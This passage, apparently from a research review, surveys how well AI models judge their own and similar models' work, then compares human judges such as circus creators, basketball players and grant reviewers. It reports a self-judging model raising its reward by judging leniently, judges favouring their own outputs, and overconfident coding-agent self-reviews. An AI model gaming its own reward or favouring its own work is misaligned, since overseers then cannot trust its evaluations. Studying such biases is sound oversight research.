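A judge can also fall behind if the performer keeps training and the judge doesn't. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, observed this with Qwen3-4B in maths. One model did both jobs, and it trained without an answer key:

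- If at least 60% of its answers to a problem agreed, training treated the majority answer as correct and also used it to teach the judge.
- If fewer than 40% agreed, the judge checked the leading answers and selected one to learn from, or the problem was skipped if none passed.
- In between, training used the majority answer without consulting the judge.

Li and colleagues then repeated the training with the judge frozen in its initial state. As the performer improved, the frozen judge's error rate rose above 35%, while the error rate of a judge that kept learning fell. The performer also improved less with the frozen judge. On the 2025 school competition, it went from solving 7.8% of problems in one try to only 9.8%, compared with 18.2% when the judge was updated.

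This experiment can't separate the effect of practising the task from the effect of practising judging, because the frozen judge had stopped learning both, while the updated one shared all its improvements with the performer. It therefore doesn't show that a judge has to keep performing. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge is a separate model that only scores responses. When the researchers froze that judge, the performer stopped improving once it reached the limit of what the judge could tell apart. When the judge kept training, the performer went on improving, so a judge can keep up by practising only judging.

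New examples don't help much if their labels are unreliable. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) followed a judge of machine-made images over five rounds of training. After each round, the researchers updated the judge on new images that it had labeled itself. Each update brought its scores closer to an outside panel's, but only briefly. The best correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

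Li and colleagues also had a model label its own examples, but they trained the judge partly on problems where most of the model's answers agreed. In maths such answers are usually right, but there is no similar check for image quality. Relying on agreement is risky even in maths. A model that Shafayat and colleagues trained to agree with itself eventually gave the same wrong answer to every problem.

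A model that both performs and judges a task can also raise its own reward by judging more leniently, without improving its work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this by continuing to train the judge on examples with known labels and by penalising the model for passing too much of its own failing work. The labelled examples alone weren't enough, because the performer's training could still push the shared model towards approving work.

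### Learning to find the flaw

Whether practice at judging helps also depends on how the judge is used. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a judge for correct verdicts clearly improved its verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan found that the same kind of reward helped only marginally when a performer had to use the judge's feedback to correct its work. A judge can correctly reject a solution without finding the mistake, in which case its feedback is of little use.

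Wu and Raghunathan's alternative relies on the fact that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can see the correct solution. They show one copy of the model the reference solution and have it criticise an attempt. A second copy, which doesn't see the reference, learns to produce the same kind of criticism and is also rewarded for correct verdicts. After training, the second copy works without references.

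The test used maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of its tries. The model revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds, using the judge's feedback. It ended with 20.6% correct with an untrained judge and 27.4% with a judge that had learned from the better-informed copy. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, got 17.8% on the same problems without a judge.

The performer can also learn from the feedback. Wu and Raghunathan took the copy that had stopped improving from practice at solving and trained it to revise its work in response to the judge. On the same group of problems, the accuracy of its first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. More practice at solving alone brought no gain. Most of this benefit didn't require a specially trained judge. In a test that also included problems the original model had never solved, first-try accuracy rose from 23.7%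 to 29.8% when the performer criticised its own work during training, and to 31.2% with the trained judge.

Smaller judges benefited from the training too. A trained judge with 4 billion parameters brought the 8-billion-parameter performer to 26.4%, nearly as high as the 27.4% with a trained judge of the performer's own size. A trained judge with 1.7 billion parameters brought it to 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge. Training in judging therefore improved the feedback enough to make up for a large difference in size, and probably for a large difference in the ability to solve the problems. These figures don't measure how many verdicts were correct.

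## Judging one's own work and the work of similar models

A judge may also have written the work it judges, or share a model with whoever did. Suppose a model overlooks a case in the primes problem, answers 25/36 instead of 13/18, and then accepts its own solution when asked to judge it. This looks like favouritism, but there are three quite different explanations:

- Correlated errors: the judge makes the same mistake again while checking. It would accept 25/36 from any performer.
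- Self-preference: something specific to the model's own writing, such as its style, raises the rating. The judge would be more likely to reject the same mistake in another model's words.
- Role: the prompt tells the judge that it is reviewing its own work, and this changes the verdict. The judge would treat the same text differently if the prompt named another author.

The remedy depends on the explanation. Using another company's model as the judge removes self-preference, for example, but it doesn't help with a mistake that both companies' models make.

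### A test that separates the three

One way to tell them apart is to use questions that the judge gets wrong when it answers them itself. The judge then sees wrong answers from different sources, with or without a label. The acceptance rates in this table are invented:

| Wrong answer shown to the judge | What the prompt says about its author | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's, with a different mistake | Nothing | 30% |
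| Another model's, with the judge's mistake | Nothing | 50% |
| The judge's own | Nothing | 55% |
| The judge's own | "You wrote this" | 65% |

The judge misses 30% of mistakes on questions this hard even when it doesn't share them. Sharing the mistake adds 20 percentage points to that rate, the judge's own writing adds 5 and the label adds 10. The comparison is fair only if the different mistakes are about equally easy to spot. The test also needs to include correct answers, to show whether a condition makes the judge worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient.

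### Do models favour their own writing?

The best-known early evidence for self-preference comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. All three models favoured their own summaries.

Nobody had established which summaries were better, but comparing the choices of two models can still reveal bias. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agree about quality, and GPT-4 chooses its own summaries over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, then GPT-3.5 should choose its own 30% of the time. For each pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair chose its own summaries too often.

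The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, and GPT-4 did so with 73.5% accuracy. After Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do this, the versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. In another experiment, they swapped the labels that named each summary's author. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then switched to the summary labelled as their own, which was an effect of the label rather than the writing. On the other set, the labels made no clear difference.

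These experiments lacked the control in the first row of the table, which measures how often the judge picks an inferior answer when it has no stake in it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies with such a control. The researchers measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer when it was worse than a rival's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. A judge that votes for the two inferior answers equally often is bad at these questions, but isn't biased towards itself.

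Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. The results varied a great deal between judges:

| Judge | Task | Chance of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
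| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

GPT-4, one of the original examples of self-preference, was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for inferior ones by other models. But the larger judges favoured their own wrong answers to knowledge questions by around 20 points. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were noisier but similar, so shared mistakes alone don't explain the remaining self-preference.

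Judges may favour their own writing because they prefer text that is predictable to them, as a model's own writing usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with nine open models by comparing outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on medical ones. Predictability may therefore explain most of the self-preference on medical tasks but not on programming tasks. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

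### Newer judges, with and without an answer key

Newer models still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without a reference answer and without seeing which model wrote each one.

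If all eight judges ranked the answers identically, their own answers would take places 1 to 8 once each, averaging 4.5. The published win rates imply that judges placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average. Ansari and colleagues compare the place a judge gives its own answer with the average place the other seven give it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places better than the other judges did.

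This measure doesn't penalise a model for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competition, but that was still 0.32 places higher than the other judges ranked them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places.

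Hiding the authors' names does little to prevent this bias. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it either.

The study can't show that the judges were wrong, though, because physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers. A model with a mistaken belief about the best treatment will recommend that treatment in its own answers and reward it when judging. The ranking would then look like self-preference, even if the judge would have rewarded the same advice from anyone.

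Judges show almost no bias toward their own family's models when they have a good answer key. The three judges in *Puzzling-Bench* only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy scores for its own family's models with the average of the other two judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Anthropic's models 0.3 points higher, Claude Opus 5.5 scored them 0.1 points lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored OpenAI's models 0.2 points higher.

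An earlier version of the test used worse references, which a program had copied from the first hidden passage of each published solution. That passage was sometimes a step in the reasoning instead of the answer. With those references, Claude Opus 4.8 gave its own family 1.4 points more. The change is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from one judge on 255 puzzles. The puzzles also had short answers, which leave less room for a preferred style than medical advice does. So a good reference probably helps, but the contrast with the medical study doesn't show by how much.

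### Making the same mistakes

A judge from a different family can still share the performer's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' answers are. Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so the measure corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa, described earlier.

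Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of five-option multiple-choice questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option a quarter of the time, which adds 1% and brings chance agreement to 65%. If the models agree on 79% of the questions, they are 14 points above chance out of a possible 35, so their similarity is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4. The full version of this measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

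Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without reference answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

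More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, which could by itself make similarity correlate with score. But the partial correlation, controlling for accuracy, was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. A judge can show the bias without having such a preference. The solving judge described earlier, for example, accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose this judge and two performers all answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and the other 40 incorrectly. One performer gives the judge's wrong answer on 20 of those 40, and the other does so on 5. The judge scores them 80% and 65%, although each got 60% right. Real judges don't apply this rule so strictly, but they often compare an answer with their own.

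The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models available by early 2025 into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The better models were more similar to one another, even after correcting for accuracy.

*Puzzling-Bench* provides newer evidence. On the 193 puzzles that all nine models completed without technical errors, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% overall, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. The two models had 33 failures in common, compared with about 13 if their failures were unrelated. Part of the overlap is due to difficulty, since there were 17 puzzles that no model solved. Two models can also fail the same puzzle with different wrong answers, in which case a supervisor can still tell from their disagreement that something is wrong.

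### Judges from the same family and from others

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) directly compared how well models judge their own answers, answers from other models in their family and answers from other families. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, ranging from sudoku and competition maths to general knowledge, and used 21 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families for the main comparison. To measure how much each judge would help, they used the filtering gap described earlier, which is the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers.

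The gain was smallest when models judged their own work, larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The training that made the Qwen models much better at solving problems similarly reduced the gain from judging their own work and increased the gain from judging other families.

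Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could the performers' strength. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong performer, while in the cross-family comparison it also judges many weak ones. Zhou and colleagues found that strong performers' mistakes are harder to catch. Strong performers also make fewer mistakes for a judge to remove, so the reading judge from the first section would raise a performer from 60% to 73%, but would raise one already at 90% only to 94%.

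Averaging over all the judges doesn't solve the problem, because a model that judges itself is always paired with a performer of similar ability. Strong performers leave little room for improvement, and weak judges often can't recognise the mistakes of weak performers. A fairer test would give one performer's answers to two equally able judges, one from the performer's model family and one from another.

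Lu and colleagues instead attribute the small gains from self-judging to some models already checking their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those by Llama and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may add little because the model has already corrected the mistakes it could find. In that case, a small gain needn't mean that the model is biased.

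Lu and colleagues found that when judges and performers came from different model families, judges accepted more wrong answers from performers whose solutions resembled their own. They measured resemblance from the text, so it reflects style as well as reasoning. These results and Goel and colleagues' suggest choosing a judge by how much its mistakes differ from the performer's, and treating a difference in family as only a rough guide.

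### Changing only the role

Telling a model that the work is its own can change its judgement even when it didn't write the work. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which it was unclear who was to blame. A timeout, for instance, could be caused by a slow server or the agent's settings. Half involved a person and an agent, and the other half involved one agent that planned the work and another that carried it out.

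Six models read each record twice, once prompted as the agent reflecting on its own failure (the actor) and once as an outside auditor (the observer). Each time, the model had to blame the failure on either the agent or something outside it. Only the assigned role differed between the two readings.

In psychology, the "actor-observer asymmetry" is people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. The table shows how often the models switched blame in this direction, with the rate of the opposite switch in brackets.

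| Model | Person and agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% (1%) | 23% (3%) |
| GPT-5 | 22% (1%) | 23% (10%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% (1%) | 23% (5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% (2%) | 31% (8%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% (4%) | 29% (3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 18% (3%) | 25% (4%) |

If the models were merely inconsistent, both kinds of switch should be about equally common. Subtracting the rate of one from the rate of the other leaves a role effect of 4 to 26 percentage points.

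GPT-5.1's 5% switch rate isn't good evidence that it is more objective. When the other party was a person, it blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time, which left few cases where it could switch. When both parties were agents, its blame was more evenly divided, and it switched in the usual direction 23% of the time.

These records had no correct answer, so they can't show which role gives the better judgement. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with questions about financial reports and databases. One step retrieved evidence, and an agent then used it to answer the question. If necessary evidence was missing, the fault lay outside the agent. If the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong, the agent was at fault.

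QwQ-32B gave a different diagnosis when its role changed in 18% of the financial cases and 27% of the database cases. But the prompts asked it to act as a defensive agent or a critical reviewer, so some of the difference may come from following instructions.

Training reduced the effect. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B to write down its role's first reaction, check it against the evidence and reach a conclusion, and they rewarded correct diagnoses. On the financial questions, the usual switch in blame fell from 22.7% of cases to 5.4%, and the share of correct diagnoses rose from 50.0% to 71.2%.

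Neither experiment shows that the actor's role makes a judge accept more bad work. In the ambiguous records, it was already established that the task had failed, and the model only had to explain why. The size of the role effect is still unclear for a judge that only accepts or rejects work. But when a judge also has to decide what went wrong and what to fix, a prompt that doesn't say who did the work is a sensible precaution.

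### Coding agents reviewing their own model's patches

In the main experiment of Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, introduced in the first section, every agent that estimated success ran on the same model that had written the patches. The researchers varied what the agents could see and how they framed the task, but not who had done the work, so the reviewers' overconfidence isn't evidence of self-preference.

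The agents estimated the chance of success before the work began, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and once the patch was finished. The researchers also ran a second kind of review, in which the prompt told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. These are the average estimates for the 100 tasks:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
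| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Confidence fell during the work, by about as much for patches that succeeded as for those that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after 75% of the steps were closer to the actual success rate, but their discrimination was only 0.53, barely better than guessing.

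Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. That would explain why all three models were slightly, though not significantly, better at telling success from failure before the work than in the ordinary review.

Asking an agent to look for bugs had a clearer benefit for calibration. One patch, which failed, added a missing identifier to a list of fields in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The agent looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

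Such examples could give too favourable an impression, because lower estimates automatically improve calibration when most patches fail. The new prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so it didn't help GPT tell them apart. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates produced much better calibration. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failing ones, and its discrimination rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.57. These two improvements might be real, but neither was statistically significant. The bug search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

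A smaller check, with 25 tasks, did vary who wrote the patch:

| Judge | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

GPT preferred its own patches to Gemini's by 23 points, and Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, by 19 points. Kaddour and colleagues read this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. However, a shared view that GPT's patches were better would explain most of the pattern without any self-preference, and GPT was also the better performer in the main experiment. Both judges were overconfident about the other model's patches, so switching to another company's reviewer wouldn't by itself have fixed the overconfidence.

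## What studies of people show

Studies of people compare judges in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some compare how practitioners and people who only evaluate judge somebody else's work, as when a novelist and a critic review the same new book. Others compare how a participant and an observer judge the participant's own task, as when a builder and a neighbour each guess when the builder will finish an extension. The novelist knows how to write novels but didn't write this one. The builder is doing the work himself, so he knows his own plans and habits but also has reasons to hope for an early finish.

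People who judge others' work well may not judge their own as well. Circus performers, for example, judge other people's acts better than their managers do, but they overrate their own acts.

### Circus performers and their managers

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) compared circus creators, who devise new acts, with managers, who decide which acts go into a show. Berg asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. They came from 43 countries and included 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Another 150 people from outside the industry made forecasts for comparison.

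Each forecaster watched ten videos, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and estimated what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg then had 13,248 members of the public watch one video each, or roughly 130 people per act. These viewers rated the act and could share the video and give the performers part of a small cash bonus. Berg judged the forecasts against their reactions.

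Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did. Managers were no better overall than people from outside the industry, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that they did worse on one measure. The accuracy of people who did both jobs fell between that of creators and pure managers. The creators' advantage came from judging novel acts, which managers tended to undervalue. Some novel acts flopped, but some of the biggest successes were also highly novel. Creators lost their advantage when forecasting the success of their own acts, because they were too optimistic.

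Lee (2016) notes in an article for Stanford's business school that most of the managers had once been creators. Many could presumably still have devised an act. The study therefore compares current creators with mostly former ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing people who can do the task with people who can't.

Berg didn't control who became a manager, and cautious people may be more likely to move into management. A laboratory experiment avoided this problem by assigning the roles at random. "Creators" first thought up new products, while "managers" wrote down criteria for evaluating new products. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas by how well they expected each to do with consumers. Earlier consumer tests had established the correct order, and the best idea was also highly novel. Creators were significantly more likely than managers to rank it first.

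Berg's explanation is that generating ideas starts with divergent thinking, a search for unusual combinations that might work. Evaluating them takes convergent thinking, which compares ideas with what the judge already knows. Creators do both, while managers go straight to comparing new ideas with past successes.

The experiment is good evidence that even briefly generating ideas changes how people judge. It is weaker evidence that doing so makes them more accurate. The best product was also the most novel, so a stronger taste for novelty would have been enough to make people rank it first. The circus study is less open to this objection because its novel acts included failures as well as hits.

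Creators lost their advantage even in judging other people's acts in one case, when their own poor ideas had previously succeeded with audiences. INSEAD Knowledge attributes this to overconfidence, though such creators may also have learned the wrong lesson about what audiences like.

### Predicting a free throw

The quality of a circus act is partly a matter of taste, but a prediction about a basketball shot can be checked against the result. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) had 30 men watch videos of free throws and predict whether each shot would go in. Ten played in Italy's professional league, and ten were students who had never played. The other ten were five coaches and five sports journalists, who watched basketball as part of their work.

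The researchers filmed 12 throws, half of them successful, and cut each one off at ten different points. The shortest clips lasted 0.43 seconds, and the ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds. The longest lasted 1.62 seconds, by which time the ball was close to the basket. After each clip, the viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The table gives averages over all the clips, and its last column leaves out the "I don't know" answers.

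| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Players were right much more often than the other two groups and were rarely wrong. Coaches and journalists gave about as many right answers as the novices, despite having followed basketball for an average of 17 years. They also gave the most wrong answers. Watching may have made them more willing to commit to an answer without making them more accurate, but their difference from the novices wasn't statistically significant.

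The players' advantage began before the ball was in the air, so they must have been reading the shooter's body. Aglioti and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a second experiment, using magnetic pulses to measure how excitable people's motor systems were while they watched clips. Basketball shots produced a stronger response than football kicks in players, coaches and journalists. But only the players' hand muscles responded more to misses than to successful shots, and only when the clip ended as the ball left the hand. At that moment, the only joint angle that differed between misses and successful shots was that of the shooter's little finger. The researchers conclude that players predict a shot's outcome by simulating the movement with the brain systems they use to shoot.

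This comparison has some of the same complications as Berg's. Aglioti and colleagues describe the coaches and journalists as having no direct motor experience of basketball, but the coaches had played, and had stopped an average of 9.4 years earlier. So half of the "watchers" were former performers, like most of the circus managers, although the coaches may never have played professionally. The watchers were also about nine years older than the players on average.

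It is also possible that people who read others' movements well are more likely to become professional players. But practice itself seems to help. *Concurrent Imitative Movement During Action Observation Facilitates Accuracy of Outcome Prediction* (Unenaka, Ikudome and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people practised throwing darts without seeing their own movements or the dart's flight. They still became better at predicting where darts would land.

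Unenaka and colleagues compared 12 university basketball players with 12 less skilled students. The participants watched free throws with the ball hidden and predicted whether each would fall short, go in or go long. The skilled players were more accurate, but they got worse when they had to flex a wrist as if taking the shot themselves. The less skilled students improved when they flexed a wrist in imitation of the shooter. Having the skill helped people judge the shots, but making their own shooting movement while watching could make their judgments less accurate.

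### Reviewing research in one's own field

The scientists who review grant applications are all practitioners, but some do research much closer to a given application's topic than others. These reviewers probably understand the proposal better, but they may also want their field to get more money, whatever the quality of the proposal.

The economist Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found both effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. An earlier draft, Li (2013), explains how to tell them apart. Better information helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, because the reviewer sees more clearly which is which. Bias in favour of the field helps all applications from it. Here are some invented chances of funding:

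| Reviewer | Strong application | Weak application |
|---|---|---|
| From another field | 30% | 10% |
| From the same field, better informed | 36% | 4% |
| From the same field, biased | 35% | 15% |
| From the same field, better informed and biased | 41% | 9% |

Information widens the gap between strong and weak applications' chances of funding from 20 points to 32. Bias raises both chances by 5 points, so the gap stays the same. With both information and bias, the weak application is almost as likely to get funding as it would be with a reviewer from another field.

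Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Measuring the quality of the applications was harder because funded applicants have more money for research, so they would probably publish more even if the committee had chosen at random. According to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), which describes an early version of the study, Li counted only publications and citations from the preliminary research behind each application. Applicants often published this research whether or not they got the grant.

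That version covered more than 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent committee member who did related work raised an application's chance of funding by 3% and made the committee over 50% more sensitive to quality. In the published version, the benefits of expertise slightly outweigh the harm from bias. Excluding reviewers who did related work would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

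A net benefit of 3% is small, and citations can't measure all the harm bias does. Li also worries that scientists outside an established circle will stop applying, or never enter the field, if they expect insiders to favour one another.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, cite a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. They may have noticed more faults, or the blinding may have removed a reason to be kind. In either case, knowing how close a reviewer is to the work isn't enough to predict the direction of their bias.

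Italy assigns professors to academic promotion committees at random, which lets researchers test whether better performers make better judges. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* found that committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations and advanced faster. Because assignment was random, this can't be explained by strong researchers joining committees with strong candidates. However, these members also steered their committees towards criteria that emphasised impact, which were similar to the measures the study used to score candidates. Their success may therefore come partly from using those criteria, rather than from recognising quality better.

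The better-published members made their colleagues work harder too, which the study attributes to concern for reputation. A two-year term on a committee reduced members' output by about 20% of what they would typically publish in a year, and the reduction was largest for very productive researchers in small teams.

Academic committees also show something like the affinity bias that Goel and colleagues found in language models. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 research paper abstracts. Candidates whose research closely resembled that of committee members were more likely to be selected, regardless of the quality of their publications.

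### Forecasting when one's own work will be done

The judges in all these studies assess other people's work, except for the circus creators, who also forecast their own acts. Research on the "planning fallacy" deals with people judging their own projects. The fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. More than half missed even the date they had given assuming everything would go as badly as possible.

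The students' forecasts were badly calibrated, but they had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer usually did.

Buehler and colleagues then examined whether observers do better. They took 41 students who had forecast when they would finish a computer assignment and matched each with three observers. Every observer saw the assignment, the deadline and the student's forecast. Some also read the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, others read how early or late the student had finished similar work in the past, and a third group read both.

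| | Students | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Average bias | 1.3 days too early | 1.7 days too late |
| Average error in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Correlation with actual times | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

The observers were too pessimistic, and their average error was larger than the students', though not significantly. They could tell fast finishers from slow ones about as well as the students could, but much of this may have come from the students' own forecasts, which correlated with theirs at 0.57 to 0.65.

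Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when they wrote down their reasoning, compared with 2% of the students. The observers also mentioned possible problems about four times as often. But in a related experiment, students who had just recalled how late they usually finished still made forecasts that were too early. This optimistic bias disappeared only when they also had to connect their past experience with the current assignment, and even then the typical size of their errors didn't shrink.

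### Watching somebody else do the task

Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, designed a stricter comparison. Two students sat across a table from each other, and a coin flip decided which of them would do a task while the other watched. The task was either to count out 250 sheets of paper or to find the spelling mistakes in a one-page story. Both students privately estimated how long it would take, or, in other pairs, how long it had just taken. Nobody could see a watch, and the observers didn't see the participants' estimates. These are the medians for 106 pairs, in minutes:

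| Task | Estimate made | Participants | Observers | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paper | Before | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Counting paper | After | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Checking spelling | Before | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Checking spelling | After | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Both roles made the same mistakes, underestimating the paper counting and overestimating the spelling check. To compare them, Roy and colleagues used

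bias = log(estimated time / actual time),

which is zero for a perfect estimate, negative for one that is too short and positive for one that is too long. On this measure, there was no significant difference between participants and observers for either task, before or after. If participants had been biased because they wanted to look quick or careful, the observers shouldn't have shared the bias.

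Unlike the observers, however, the participants had some idea of whether they would be fast or slow compared with other people. Before the task, the participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual times, while the observers' averaged −0.06. The observers' estimates correlated with the participants' at 0.36, so the observers must have picked up some of the same cues, but evidently not the ones related to speed.

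After the task, which observers had watched in full, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.54 for participants and 0.55 for observers. This suggests that a participant's advantage is greatest when forecasting and may disappear when an observer can follow the work.

A second experiment, in which students gave a short speech, also found no significant difference between speakers' and listeners' estimates of its length. The median speech lasted 35 seconds, but the median estimate was a minute. People who remembered more separate ideas from the speech tended to overestimate its length more, whether they had spoken or listened. Roy and colleagues therefore think the bias comes from the task and what people remember of it, not from performing it.

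They also reviewed five earlier studies that had compared participants' and observers' forecasts:

- Two found participants more optimistic than observers. One of these was the study by Buehler and colleagues, and the other was by Newby-Clark and colleagues in 2000.
- Three found no difference in bias: Byram in 1997, Hinds in 1999 and Jørgensen in 2004.

Jørgensen's study of software projects is the closest to the kind of work that AI agents do. People who were going to take part in a project predicted its duration more accurately than people who weren't, though both groups were equally biased.

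Roy and colleagues suggest that the five studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. The two that found participants more optimistic asked when a task would be finished, while the others asked how long it would take. A finishing date also depends on when people start and what else comes up, and participants may be especially inclined to ignore those factors. But even in those two studies, observers were no more accurate overall. Taking an outsider's view can remove optimism, but so can a fixed correction. Adding 1.3 days to every forecast by Buehler's computer students would have brought their average bias to zero without changing how well they could tell fast from slow.

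### Programmers and outside experts

Participants and observers can also both be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

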